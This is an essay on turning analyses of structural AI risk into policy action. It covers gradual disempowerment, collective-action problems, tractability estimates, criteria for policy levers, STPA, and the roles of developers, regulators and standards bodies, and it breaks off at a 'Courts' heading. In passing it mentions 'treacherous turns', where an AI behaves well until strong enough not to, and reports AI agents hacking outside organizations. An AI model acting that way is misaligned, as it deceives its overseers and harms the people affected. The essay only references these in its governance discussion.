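# Turning analysis of structural AI risk into action

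## What structural risk is, and the complaint that it gives nobody anything to do

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is risk that comes from the incentives and institutions around the technology, and it can arise without malice or malfunction. A company that cuts short its safety tests because a rival is about to launch adds to it. So does a surveillance system that works as intended but makes another government more nervous and quicker to escalate in a crisis. The idea comes from AI governance, the field that studies how companies, states and international bodies steer AI. Researchers in the field have since produced many diagnoses of structural risk, meaning accounts of how such a risk arises, but a common complaint is that these diagnoses give nobody anything to do.

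Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because they thought the usual way of classifying AI risks left a gap. Most analysts at the time divided the risks into misuse, where people use AI to do harm, for instance with faked video or an armed drone, and accidents, where systems behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both views focus only on the last step in a causal chain, and so lead to remedies aimed at that step, such as codes of ethics, restrictions on plainly dangerous products, and punishment of culprits. To test for structural causes, they ask whether the risk would stay about the same if one agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, acted differently. If it would, the cause lies in the situation that all the agents share.

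They illustrate this with the railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced European governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise fully or not at all. Historians still argue over how much this mattered, but the railways may have helped to widen the war even though they ran as planned and nobody misused them.

Existing structures shape how people build and use AI, and AI in turn changes those structures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the first effect with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and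 they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The main example of AI's effect on structures is nuclear deterrence, where better tracking of missiles and submarines could make a state fear for its ability to strike back. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also cite markets in which AI favours the biggest firms, and cyber operations, where an advantage for attackers would push states to break into each other's networks first.

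Zwetsloot and Dafoe also compared the structural view to asking why a slope had become so steep, when others ask what set off the avalanche. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, applied this comparison to prevention. Many hikers cross the mountain, and any of them could start the slide. Preventing it by controlling hikers means stopping every one of them, which is probably very hard, so it may work better to attend to the steepness of the trails. The structural view was therefore supposed to reveal interventions that the other views miss. But a trail usually has an owner or a warden who can reroute it, and it is much less clear who has comparable authority over the AI industry.

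Clarke and Whittlestone also held that structure is mainly a perspective on any risk, not a separate category of risks. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident and partly a product of bad incentives. On their view, it makes little sense to ask how much priority "structural risk" deserves, but one can ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other ways of reducing it.

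### Gradual disempowerment and the collective-action problem

The complaint is sharp in the case of gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces the human participation they depend on. In this scenario, AI becomes more competitive than people at one function after another, in work, decision-making, art and companionship, and whoever switches to it has a sensible reason. This could happen without a sudden takeover or AI systems conspiring to seize power. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the 2025 paper that set out the idea, discussed its political side in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. He argued that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and that this need goes away once AI can do the producing and the fighting.

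Not everyone accepts this. Wiblin asked why ownership would not protect people, since if humans own all the AI systems, the profits flow back to them and they end up richer than before. Duvenaud thought trying to set up such protections was a great idea. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply to the paper, finds the economic argument unconvincing as stated, but gives some consideration to a version of the threat in which AI systems have somewhat wrong goals but do not seek power.

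Such scenarios are hard to stop because of the collective-action problem, in which each actor does better by not restraining itself, though all would gain if all did. Suppose two AI companies could each spend six more months on safety testing. A company that skips the tests reaches the market first if its rival tests, and avoids falling behind if its rival skips them too. Both therefore skip, and both end up with more danger than either wanted. Better information does not help much, since both companies may already understand the situation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from machine speed. Two governments can sincerely hold that position and still both end up with the weapons. Legislatures, regulators and courts can change the incentives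 within a country, but no overarching authority exists to do so between countries.

### The complaint as an argument

Put as an argument, the complaint runs like this:

1. Structural harm comes from the incentives of many actors.
2. No single actor can change those incentives.
3. Research that names no actor changes nothing.
4. So the effort is better spent elsewhere.

The three premises are all at least partly empirical, and some are stronger than others. A race between companies or states involves the incentives of many actors almost by definition. In other cases, how many actors are involved is a question of fact. At Uber, some of the pressure came from the market, but some came from inside the firm, and the chief executive could have eased that part unilaterally. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) likewise traces the danger to the organizations that build AI, which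 may drift toward failure through the same dynamics that preceded three earlier technological disasters. It argues that a company can complete every safety process and still drift, because the dynamics work through those processes. If that is right, more red-teaming (hiring people to attack a system to find its faults) will not be enough. But the managers and board of a single firm can change how it works.

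The claim that no single actor can change the incentives is the easiest to check against evidence, and as a general statement it is false. A legislature that makes developers liable for certain harms changes the incentives of every developer in its territory at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say the usual obstacle to domestic regulation is that regulators lack resources and competence, which is far from making it impossible. The claim is much stronger internationally. They say that an effective international norm needs a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor them and political means to punish whoever crosses them. Even then it may fail. Still, several actors together may be able to do what none can do alone, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as cases where states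 did so. They accept most of what the complaint says about incentives and conclude that people should start work on norms and institutions early.

A single counterexample would disprove the claim that research naming no actor changes nothing. The weaker claim that such research seldom changes much is more plausible but harder to check. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, once objected to judging a different piece of writing by a limited number of theories of change. A theory of change lists the steps expected to lead from a piece of work to an outcome, with the assumption behind each step. Krueger wrote that influence is often diffuse and hard to predict or measure. That is true, but the same argument could equally be used to defend useless research.

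The conclusion also depends on a premise the complaint omits, that the same effort would achieve more elsewhere. This is a claim about tractability, or how much of a problem a given increase in effort solves, and assessing it requires its own criteria. If Clarke and Whittlestone are right, we can assess tractability only for particular measures against particular risks, not for structural risk as a whole.

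Google DeepMind has acted on a narrower version of the complaint. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its safety strategy, sorts harms into misuse, misalignment (the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe did, as harms that a change in one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. DeepMind considers these a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own approach. It also considers them much harder for a developer to address, because the remedies often require new norms or institutions. The strategy therefore concentrates on misuse and misalignment, though DeepMind expects much of its technical work to be relevant to structural risks too. This reasoning concerns what a developer can do and leaves open what a parliament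 can do. A developer is also one of the actors whose incentives produce the risk, so its judgement that the remedy lies with other institutions deserves some suspicion.

The word "structural" may make that judgement easier to reach. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), Krueger held that most existential risk from AI (human extinction or something comparably final) is structural, as climate change is. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, commented under the post that the word suggests no specific person or organization was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger does not seem to want the word to excuse anybody. Responding to Clarke and Whittlestone, Krueger found it hard to believe that Uber's engineers had not realised the car would be less safe, and said they had chosen to put looking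 good ahead of safety. Krueger has also recommended using legal distinctions that run from intent through oblique intent (harm as a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of harm) and negligence (a chance the person should have known about) to pure accident. Many structural cases fall somewhere in the middle of that range, where a court may hold someone responsible despite the bad incentives.

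### The exchange under Forethought's announcement

When Forethought, a small research group that studies how to handle the transition to very capable AI, announced its launch on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025, a reader asked whether plans to avoid gradual disempowerment would be in scope. A member of the group said they would, but that opinions within the team varied, and gave three reasons for being less convinced than some colleagues. People might well foresee the bad scenarios and act to stop them, especially with advanced AI to help. The more likely scenarios might be "alien" but not particularly bad. And if the outcome was bad, it seemed "particularly hard to steer the course of history away" from it.

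Krueger replied that many people were not seeing the scenarios coming, including AI safety researchers, who had been too optimistic that companies would put safety ahead of competitiveness. Krueger added that foresight would not be enough anyway, because the scenarios result from social dilemmas, or collective-action problems. Krueger partly agreed about steering. In Krueger's summary, the Forethought member thought the problem won't be neglected and isn't tractable. Krueger thought it is neglected now, "could require a lot of work to become tractable", and seems important enough to warrant the work.

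They disagree less than it seems, since neither thinks the problem is easy to influence at present. They differ over whether early research can make it easier, and the history of older problems that once looked hopeless is better evidence on that question than their arguments in a forum thread. Krueger has the heavier burden of proof, because anyone can say that more work might make an intractable problem tractable. Duvenaud has conceded part of the point, calling gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than the study of treacherous turns, in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. He also admitted in the interview with Wiblin that the research is at a "beta" stage.

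Although the Forethought member was the more doubtful of the two, they drew a more practical conclusion than Krueger. The more one believes in gradual disempowerment, the member wrote, the more valuable it becomes to have a single project, perhaps a multilateral one, develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work), instead of many competing companies and countries. The member was very unsure of this, but it follows directly from the diagnosis and is a decision governments could take. Krueger's conclusions were vaguer: more public awareness and political will, and more attention to how to organize society after such AI arrives.

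Forethought later published *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, a list of what it calls "pretty concrete projects". The first is an independent organization that would test the character traits of AI systems and hold developers to their own published specifications. A founder or funder can see from an entry like that what to set up, which is the kind of answer people making the complaint are asking for.

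### Kilian's recommendations as a specimen

Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) illustrates the gap, though one paper cannot show how often structural research names an actor. The paper, posted in June 2024 and last revised in May 2025, aims to classify structural risks and propose a way of studying them. The revised version distinguishes structural causes that come before an AI hazard, AI systems that shift the structure, and feedback loops between the two. Kilian treats trust, power and incentives as the driving forces, and maps them from the individual to the global level to find points of intervention. One example suggests that a single government can change a whole industry's incentives, though not always in the way it hopes. In Kilian's account, US restrictions on chip sales to China set off a black market and sped up China's own chip-making.

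The complaint's validity depends on whether the recommendations contain levers. A lever is a specific decision that a specific actor has the power to make and that would change the risk. The paper's policy discussion opens with nine recommendations, though another reader might count one or two more or fewer.

| Recommendation | Actor named | Decision named |
|---|---|---|
| Raise awareness among companies, military planners and the policy community | No, only the audience | No |
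| Expand futures and foresight research | Government bodies and research institutes | Loosely |
| Build a structural risk index and use it in simulations | No | Yes |
| Run tabletop exercises and wargames | No | Loosely |
| Adopt a perspective of "antifragility" (growing stronger under stress) | "Leaders" | No |
| Give high-risk systems redundancies and backstops | No | Yes |
| Research kill switches and limited lifespans for AI agents | No | Loosely |
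| Consider safety-by-design, as in cybersecurity | The AI safety community | No |
| Stage pauses at chosen points in development, with more testing | No | Yes |

None of the nine proposals links a specific actor to a specific decision. The call for more foresight research comes closest, and a lenient reader could count it. The structural risk index, for example, would combine measures of how fast AI spreads, how deeply companies and armed forces adopt it, what policies exist and how much people depend on it, all on a common scale. Kilian names the index's intended users, including policymakers and intelligence analysts, but doesn't say what score should prompt any of them to act or what they should do.

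Judging the paper on this alone is a little unfair, since its main aims were a classification and a research agenda. Some of what is missing is also fairly easy to supply. Staged pauses become a candidate lever once somebody specifies which company's board or which regulator would order the pause, and at what point in development. The board might well refuse for fear of its competitors, but there would then be a particular body to persuade or compel.

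## How to test whether a diagnosis leads to action

Even if a board or regulator were named to run Kilian's staged pauses, it would remain unclear whether that body would order a pause and whether a pause would help. Evaluators of American anti-poverty programmes faced a similar difficulty from the 1960s on. They could measure school attendance or unemployment before and after a programme, but they seldom examined the assumptions behind it, so they learned little about why it had worked or failed. Weiss (1995), in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, proposed basing evaluation on a programme's theory of change, the set of assumptions about how it leads to its intended results. Evaluators would write these assumptions down, then collect data on each one to find which had failed.

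Weiss's example is a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people. The theory is that if they learn work habits and a trade, they will find jobs. Weiss breaks this into fifteen smaller steps. Young people have to hear of the course, sign up and keep attending. Trainers have to teach skills that employers want, decently paid jobs have to exist nearby, employers have to hire the trainees, and the trainees have to stay. If nine in ten of the people who reached each step got through it, only about a fifth would complete all fifteen. Real schemes usually have small effects. Two years into a celebrated scheme in San Diego, about 6 percent more of the participants had jobs than of a control group, and some of that difference later faded.

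Writing the steps down also reveals rival explanations. If young people are out of work because the local economy has no jobs for them, better training will not help much, and the programme needs a different theory. In 2007, Rogers wrote in *Theory-Based Evaluation* that the use of such theories was commonplace, though often simplistic.

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) adapted the idea to research on AI policy. In Dafoe's model, research first produces assets, such as technical solutions, a shared view of the risks, or advisers whom officials trust. Those assets later help someone, such as a chief executive, a general or a diplomat, make a decision well. Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research lies in assets other than the written findings, mainly the people it trains and the standing it gives them. This theory of change is much harder to check than Weiss's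 because the researchers may not know for years which decision they are preparing for, while Weiss's evaluators knew what their programme was for.

### Tractability in numbers

A complete chain does not show that the work deserves money ahead of something else. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and labour do the most good, often compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Each is a ratio:

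- Importance = benefit ÷ percent of the problem solved
- Tractability = percent of the problem solved ÷ percent increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percent increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying the factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the benefit per extra dollar. Tractability works like an elasticity in economics, which measures the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent.

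Suppose two problems will each do $10 billion of harm. The world spends $500 million a year on the first, and spending 1 percent more ($5 million) would solve 0.14 percent of it. That would prevent $14 million of harm, or $2.80 per extra dollar. The second problem is ten times less tractable, so spending 1 percent more would solve only 0.014 percent of it. But the world spends just $5 million a year on it, so an extra $50,000 would prevent $1.4 million of harm, or $28 per extra dollar. Extra money does more good on the less tractable problem because that problem is a hundred times more neglected. Krueger's case for working on gradual disempowerment has roughly this form.

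Structural problems may be less tractable than others, but according to one argument, the tractability of most problems that people seriously study falls within about a hundredfold range. The argument assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. Suppose one doubling has a 10 percent chance of solving a typical problem. If a problem were ten times more tractable, one doubling would more or less solve it, and such problems are rare. If it were ten times less tractable, reaching the same 10 percent chance would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. Most solvable problems would probably reach that chance with so large an increase.

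Structural risks may be exceptions. Returns need not be logarithmic. For example, a treaty that needs five signatures may achieve almost nothing with four. Some problems have no solution, and nobody knows how to approach others. The mathematician Richard Hamming said nobody at Bell Labs worked on teleportation because they had no plan of attack, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. Critics of structural research are in effect saying that it describes problems of this kind. Where they are right, tractability may be far below the usual range, and people should not take on a problem just because few others are working on it.

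### Six criteria for a lever

A plan to address a structural risk needs at least one lever. Six criteria help tell whether a proposal contains one and whether it is likely to work. The earlier example of two AI companies that could each spend six more months on safety tests shows how to apply them.

1. A named lever-holder. Some particular body must have the authority to act, such as a company's board or a national regulator. "Developers" and "governments", which the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mostly held responsible, are still only categories.
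2. A decision specific enough to write down. "Test more" is too vague. A board could vote on "we will release no model until six months after its training ends".
3. A cost the actor can bear if others do not follow. A company that waits alone may lose its customers. A regulator that makes both companies wait removes most of that cost, though foreign rivals remain.
4. An indicator that shows whether the measure worked. Months of testing show only that the companies complied. The number of serious faults that outsiders find after release is better evidence.
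5. A commitment that the actor can reverse, which means withdraw or amend at modest cost if it proves mistaken. A legislature could let the waiting period expire after two years unless it votes to renew it.
6. Resistance to evasion and backfire. A company might release its model early and call it a preview. Measures can also make things worse, as the US chip controls did in Kilian's account.

Reversibility is the hardest of these to judge, because AI is changing quickly. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that society can change a technology easily while it is young, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge concluded that people who must decide early should prefer decisions they can correct later.

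A measure that is easy to undo is also a weak commitment. A company can withdraw a promise to test for six more months at any time. Its rival knows this, so the promise gives the rival little reason to slow down. Restraint in a collective-action problem has to be believable, and it is more believable when it is hard to abandon. A law with a fixed term is a compromise, because the companies cannot drop it on the day a competitor launches, but the legislature can let it lapse if it turns out to be useless.

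### A worked map

A full map starts with the outcome somebody wants and works backwards to a task that a researcher could begin now. For example, one claim from the political side of gradual disempowerment is that a state funded by AI profits will need its citizens less. One possible response, set out in the table, is to give parliament firm control over this money before there is much of it. Each probability is an illustrative guess at the chance that a step succeeds, given that the claim is true and the steps below it have succeeded.

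| Step | Entry | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Citizens keep real influence over a state that lives on AI profits | Everything below | 0.012 |
| Institution | Parliament's control of public spending | Control of spending preserves citizens' influence even when they no longer supply the money | 0.5 |
| Lever-holder | The majority in the national parliament | Later majorities keep the law once the sums are large | 0.4 |
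| Decision | A law that lets the government spend AI revenue only after a yearly vote on published accounts | Parliament passes it while the sums are small | 0.2 |
| Evidence needed | Whether early parliamentary control of oil money kept governments answerable | The findings persuade a finance committee | 0.5 |
| Research task | Compare oil states that had such control with those that did not | The comparison gives a usable answer | 0.6 |

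The five probabilities multiply to 1.2 percent, or about 1 in 80, and anyone who gives the original claim even odds should halve that. Passing the law is the least likely step. If passage were certain, the total would rise to 6 percent, whereas making the research certain to succeed would raise it only to 2 percent. If the research were certain both to succeed and to persuade the committee, the total would still be only 4 percent.

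Oil states are the obvious comparison because many of their governments rely on oil money instead of taxes. Political scientists disagree about how much the money itself weakens democracy, and Norway grew rich on oil while staying democratic. On these numbers, though, it would be more useful to find out when a majority has ever limited its own government's power than to do another study of oil states. For example, a party that expects to lose the next election might want to limit what its successor can spend.

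The law does well on several of the six criteria: it has a lever-holder and a decision, it costs little while AI revenue is small, and no other country has to follow. Evasion is a bigger worry, since a government could take its share as free computing power or leave the profits in a state-owned company outside the budget. A later parliament could also repeal the law, and the diagnosis implies that it would have less to fear from its citizens if it did. Requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal would make the law more durable, but would also make any mistakes in it harder to fix.

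Multiplying probabilities this way can mislead, because anyone can make a plan look hopeless by cutting it into enough steps, and a single chain ignores other routes to the same outcome. Weiss advised evaluators to follow several theories at once and abandon one only when the evidence shows that its effects have petered out. Leveson and Thomas (2018) raise a more basic objection in *STPA Handbook*. Putting probabilities on a chain of events assumes that the events follow a statistical pattern, and they say that software and people do not. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), on the lessons of past disasters for AI, cites Leveson's view that probability is unknowable. The numbers in the table are good enough for comparing the steps, but not for setting a budget.

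### Two attempts to get from diagnosis to lever

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) say they think existing laws miscategorise AI by treating it as a product, a platform or infrastructure, because each analogy leaves something out. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. An AI system qualifies if others must organize their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass it. It need not be conscious or have legal personhood. They then trace how five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) flow among the four actors, to find where AI has upset the balance. As a remedy, they favour a system of checks and balances with many partly independent authorities.

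The framework helps locate some problems, including places where the law still assumes a human decision-maker, such as the rules that require public agencies to give reasons. A court or legislature could act on these. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also point out that regulation tends to begin at deployment, after the main design choices have been made. By then organizations may have rebuilt their procedures around a system and find it hard to remove, much as Collingridge would have expected.

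Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues offer the fourth actor as a diagnostic device, and it may be a good one for noticing that nobody has taken responsibility. But calling an AI system an actor does not identify who has the power to change what it does. In one of their examples, a bank's fraud-detection system freezes a customer's account. The customer may well experience the system as the one deciding, but only the bank's managers have the authority to change its threshold or have a clerk review each case, so somebody still has to work back from the system to the bank.

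System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, starts with the people and organizations in control. It assumes that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas give an example from Washington state, where a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. No component failed and nobody misused anything, but the motion of the ferries triggered the device in the cars on board, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

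An STPA analyst works in four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, and the dangerous states of the system that lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who directs or limits whom, and what information comes back.
3. Take each control action and ask how it could do harm if the controller left it out, took it when it was wrong, took it at the wrong time, or continued it for too long or too short a time.
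4. Explain why each of those errors might occur, for instance because a regulator's information arrives late.

Leveson and Thomas interpret control broadly to include regulation, insurance, the courts and incentives, so the diagram can show a ministry as well as a valve. They also apply the method to companies. In one example, project managers are rewarded more for meeting schedules and budgets than for quality and safety, and contractors work with minimal supervision. A simple remedy for the supervision problem is to make the contractors' manager responsible for overseeing them.

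*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to Avola, a program that helps caseworkers in one Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. Eight people from the municipality, civil society organizations and municipal ombudsmen's offices took part. Their contributions revealed hazards that the city's public register of algorithms would not have shown by itself, including wrongful decisions that citizens could not contest. Eight participants is a small number, but in a single city it is fairly easy to find people who can act on the findings. A product owner at the municipality commissions changes to the software, and an ombudsman has a mandate from the city council to investigate.

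An unsigned and undated web chapter, *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System*, attempts the same for the whole political economy of advanced AI. It lists 14 kinds of controller, 26 control actions and 65 ways those actions could be unsafe, then derives nine scenarios of harm and 22 remedies from them. In one scenario, competition authorities review mergers while power in the AI industry concentrates through long, exclusive contracts for computing capacity, which merger review does not cover. The proposed remedy, extending merger law to such contracts, gives a legislature something definite to decide, which none of Kilian's nine recommendations did.

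The chapter also grades each control action on a seven-step ladder of justification, from coercion to open deliberation. Its companion page, *STPA and STAMP*, describes the ladder as an extension for social systems, so the results do not come from standard STPA alone. The chapter names no author or institution, so its credibility depends on its reasoning, and some of its claims are too strong. It says that if somebody adopts a remedy, the system will respond as predicted, because the prediction follows from the structure. A diagram of the world economy cannot support that guarantee. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, it is still an open question whether the accident model behind STPA is useful for AI systems at all.

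The chapter's checkpoints have a related weakness. The one at 36 months tests whether governments have adopted at least three of eight proposed rules, but not whether the risk has fallen. Some of the statistics the chapter proposes, such as an index of the tasks that AI has taken over in each occupation, would be better indicators. Leveson and Thomas recommend watching for signs that an assumption behind a safety measure no longer holds. For the parliamentary spending law, one such sign would be AI money reaching the government outside the budget.

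### Whether the criteria favour small problems

Tests like these can push people towards whatever is easy to count or politically convenient. Weiss noted the worry that community programmes would concentrate on whatever evaluators measured, as teachers teach to the test. Weiss also cited critics who thought that evaluators, wanting to be relevant to policy, took their questions from the current political agenda and neglected other explanations of the problem.

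Ranking remedies by how many of the six criteria they meet can put an easy remedy above a more important one, as two of the 22 remedies in the STPA chapter show. One is a quarterly estimate of how far freely downloadable AI models lag behind the best closed ones. A government AI safety institute could publish it without a new law, at little cost, and stop at any time. The other is an international inspection regime for AI infrastructure, meant to lower the risk of war between the United States and China. It would take about a decade and need both governments to agree, and withdrawing from it could itself look like a step towards conflict. The quarterly estimate meets more of the criteria, although the inspection regime addresses a far greater danger.

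The criteria are more useful for finding what a plan lacks than for scoring it, and anyone comparing plans has to judge their importance separately. Inspection lacks, among other things, an agreed account of what inspectors would verify. The chapter proposes informal talks between American and Chinese experts to work one out. A foundation could pay for those talks now, even though no government is ready to sign anything.

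Dafoe's model allows a broader reply, that early research can help create levers that do not yet exist. Dafoe expects almost any detailed plan for the international control of AI to fail if it is written many years ahead, but thinks the attempt builds competence that people can use later. His example is nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that they would need global control. When governments took up the question in 1945 and 1946, the most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, depended on the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. In Dafoe's telling, General Leslie Groves nearly scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch, who had to present it, distorted it and argued for it badly.

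The example only partly supports Dafoe, since the negotiations failed and an arms race followed. Early thinking helped produce a serious proposal but did not make the governments agree. Still, the example suggests that the first studies of a problem may make later work more productive even if they solve none of it, and the assumption of logarithmic returns leaves out this effect.

Researchers can also use the reply to defend bad research, because almost any study might prepare somebody for something. Those who rely on it should at least say what kind of decision they expect, who would make it, and what their research will give those people that they would otherwise lack. A group working on how to inspect AI infrastructure could say that it is training specialists for a future negotiating team and developing measurements that both sides could trust. After five years, a funder could check whether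 the specialists and measurements existed, even if negotiations had not begun.

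## Who can act: developers, deployers, regulators, standard setters and courts

Trained specialists and good measurements help only if somebody with authority uses them. For AI, that authority lies mostly with five groups. Developers build and release models. Deployers, such as banks and hospitals, use those models in their work. Regulators set duties and penalties under laws that legislatures pass. Standard setters write the technical detail behind those duties. Courts settle disputes and can order a company to stop a practice. Some organizations belong to more than one group. For example, a developer that runs its own chatbot is also a deployer.

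### Developers

A developer decides how its models behave, how long to test them, who may use them and whether to train the next one. A safeguard the developer adds reaches every business that later builds on the model, while one added by a customer protects only that customer's users.

In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to restrict OpenAI's work on new models. A spokesperson then said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Unlike the two companies in the earlier testing example, OpenAI stopped, and it did so without a court order, so competition evidently does not rule out all restraint. The lawsuit may have contributed, though the timing alone cannot prove it. OpenAI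 could still decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume training.

A pause at OpenAI would not slow Google. An agreement among rivals might, but it carries legal risk. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a lawsuit alleging that coordinating a slowdown breaches antitrust law. Looser joint promises are easier to make. On 29 September, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies to commission outside safety checks and to track risks during training and deployment. The accord is a weak commitment because it has no mandatory timeline or sanctions, as EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) points out.

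Developers have less control over what happens after release. They can write terms of use, but they cannot make a customer keep its human staff. If gradual disempowerment happens, it will come largely through customers' decisions.

### Deployers

A deployer decides which tasks to give an AI system, whether a person checks the results, and whether the public can still reach a human being. In November 2026, Claims Journal reported that the American insurer Allstate would offer customers an agentic assistant, meaning AI that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Allstate's managers can decide what such an assistant may settle alone and when a human claims handler must take over. Thousands of similar decisions might greatly affect human influence over the economy, though one insurer's decision has little effect. An insurer that held back from automating could end up paying for staff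 its competitors no longer needed.

Deployers also see only their own part of the market. Suppose most lenders buy the same credit model. Each can test it properly and find it accurate, but an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects will be turned away by most lenders. No single lender can correct that, and they may all fail to notice it.

The law can push deployers to keep some options open. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that since August 2026, banks in the European Union have had to tell customers about their use of chatbots. A customer who knows that the adviser is a machine can ask for a person, if the bank still employs human advisers.

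### Regulators

Regulators can bind competitors at the same time, which no developer or deployer can do alone. They can also make breaking the rules expensive. The EU's AI Act, for instance, allows fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover for banned uses of AI.

Regulators need to know what is going wrong inside the companies before they can set sensible duties. Two regulators sought that information in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to short notices of both inquiries, based on reports by Euronews and Axios. The European Commission's AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents hacked outside organizations. In October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, demanded documents on safety incidents from the same two companies. If the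 answers show that companies cut back on containment to keep pace with rivals, the regulators will have evidence of a structural cause that outsiders could otherwise only guess at.

The AI Office's requests also show the limits of a mandate, because legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to the hacking incidents. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a July amendment expanded the office's enforcement role, and the Act has separate duties for models that pose systemic risk. But neither the AI Office nor the FTC has authority over a laboratory that does no business in its territory.

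Governments also compete with each other. According to Claims Journal, the Trump administration has declined to pursue large-scale AI regulation because it fears that regulation would make it harder to compete with China. Companies reason the same way about their rivals. The policy could change, since the Democrats who won back Congress in November 2026 have stressed the need for regulation, but a new majority would face the same worry about China.

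### Standard setters and the EU's postponed duties

Technology laws tend to be vague about technical matters. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have suitable accuracy, human oversight and risk management, but it does not specify which tests a hiring tool must pass. European standards bodies, whose committees draw heavily on industry engineers, fill in that detail. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement in the Act. Companies can comply in other ways, but they must then work out what the law requires themselves and risk getting it wrong.

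The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review lists the areas covered as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The standards were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the duties only once it had confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready, with a latest possible start date for each group of systems. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Their amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, and moved the duties for stand-alone systems back 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

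Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to a wish for companies to have standards, common specifications and guidelines before the requirements bind them. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the arrangements for assessing whether systems conform to the rules were also unfinished. The politics had also shifted towards simplification and competitiveness. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only bought itself time. If Raposo is right, the same dispute will return in 2027 even if the standards are finished by then.

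Legislators postponed the law. The standards committees had no authority to do so, but their slow work gave legislators a strong reason to wait. Legislators could have let the duties begin without the standards, but that would have caused confusion and probably some unfair enforcement. A map of how a new duty would come about should therefore include the standards as a separate step with its own probability. Companies that dislike a duty and also sit on the committees have an incentive to work slowly. They need not have done so here, since writing tests for a young technology is slow anyway. Fixed dates weaken the incentive, because the duties will now start even if the standards are late again, unless legislators amend the law a second time.

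The delay left much of the Act unchanged. Disclosure rules for banks' chatbots went ahead, and the same amendment banned some additional uses of AI. But for another 16 months, employers choosing hiring tools will face roughly the same incentives as before.

Even standards published on time would miss many structural risks, because they usually cover a product or a company's procedures. A standards committee can specify how accurate a hiring tool must be and what records it must keep, but it has no say over how many employers use the same tool or how fast developers race to build the next model.

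### Courts

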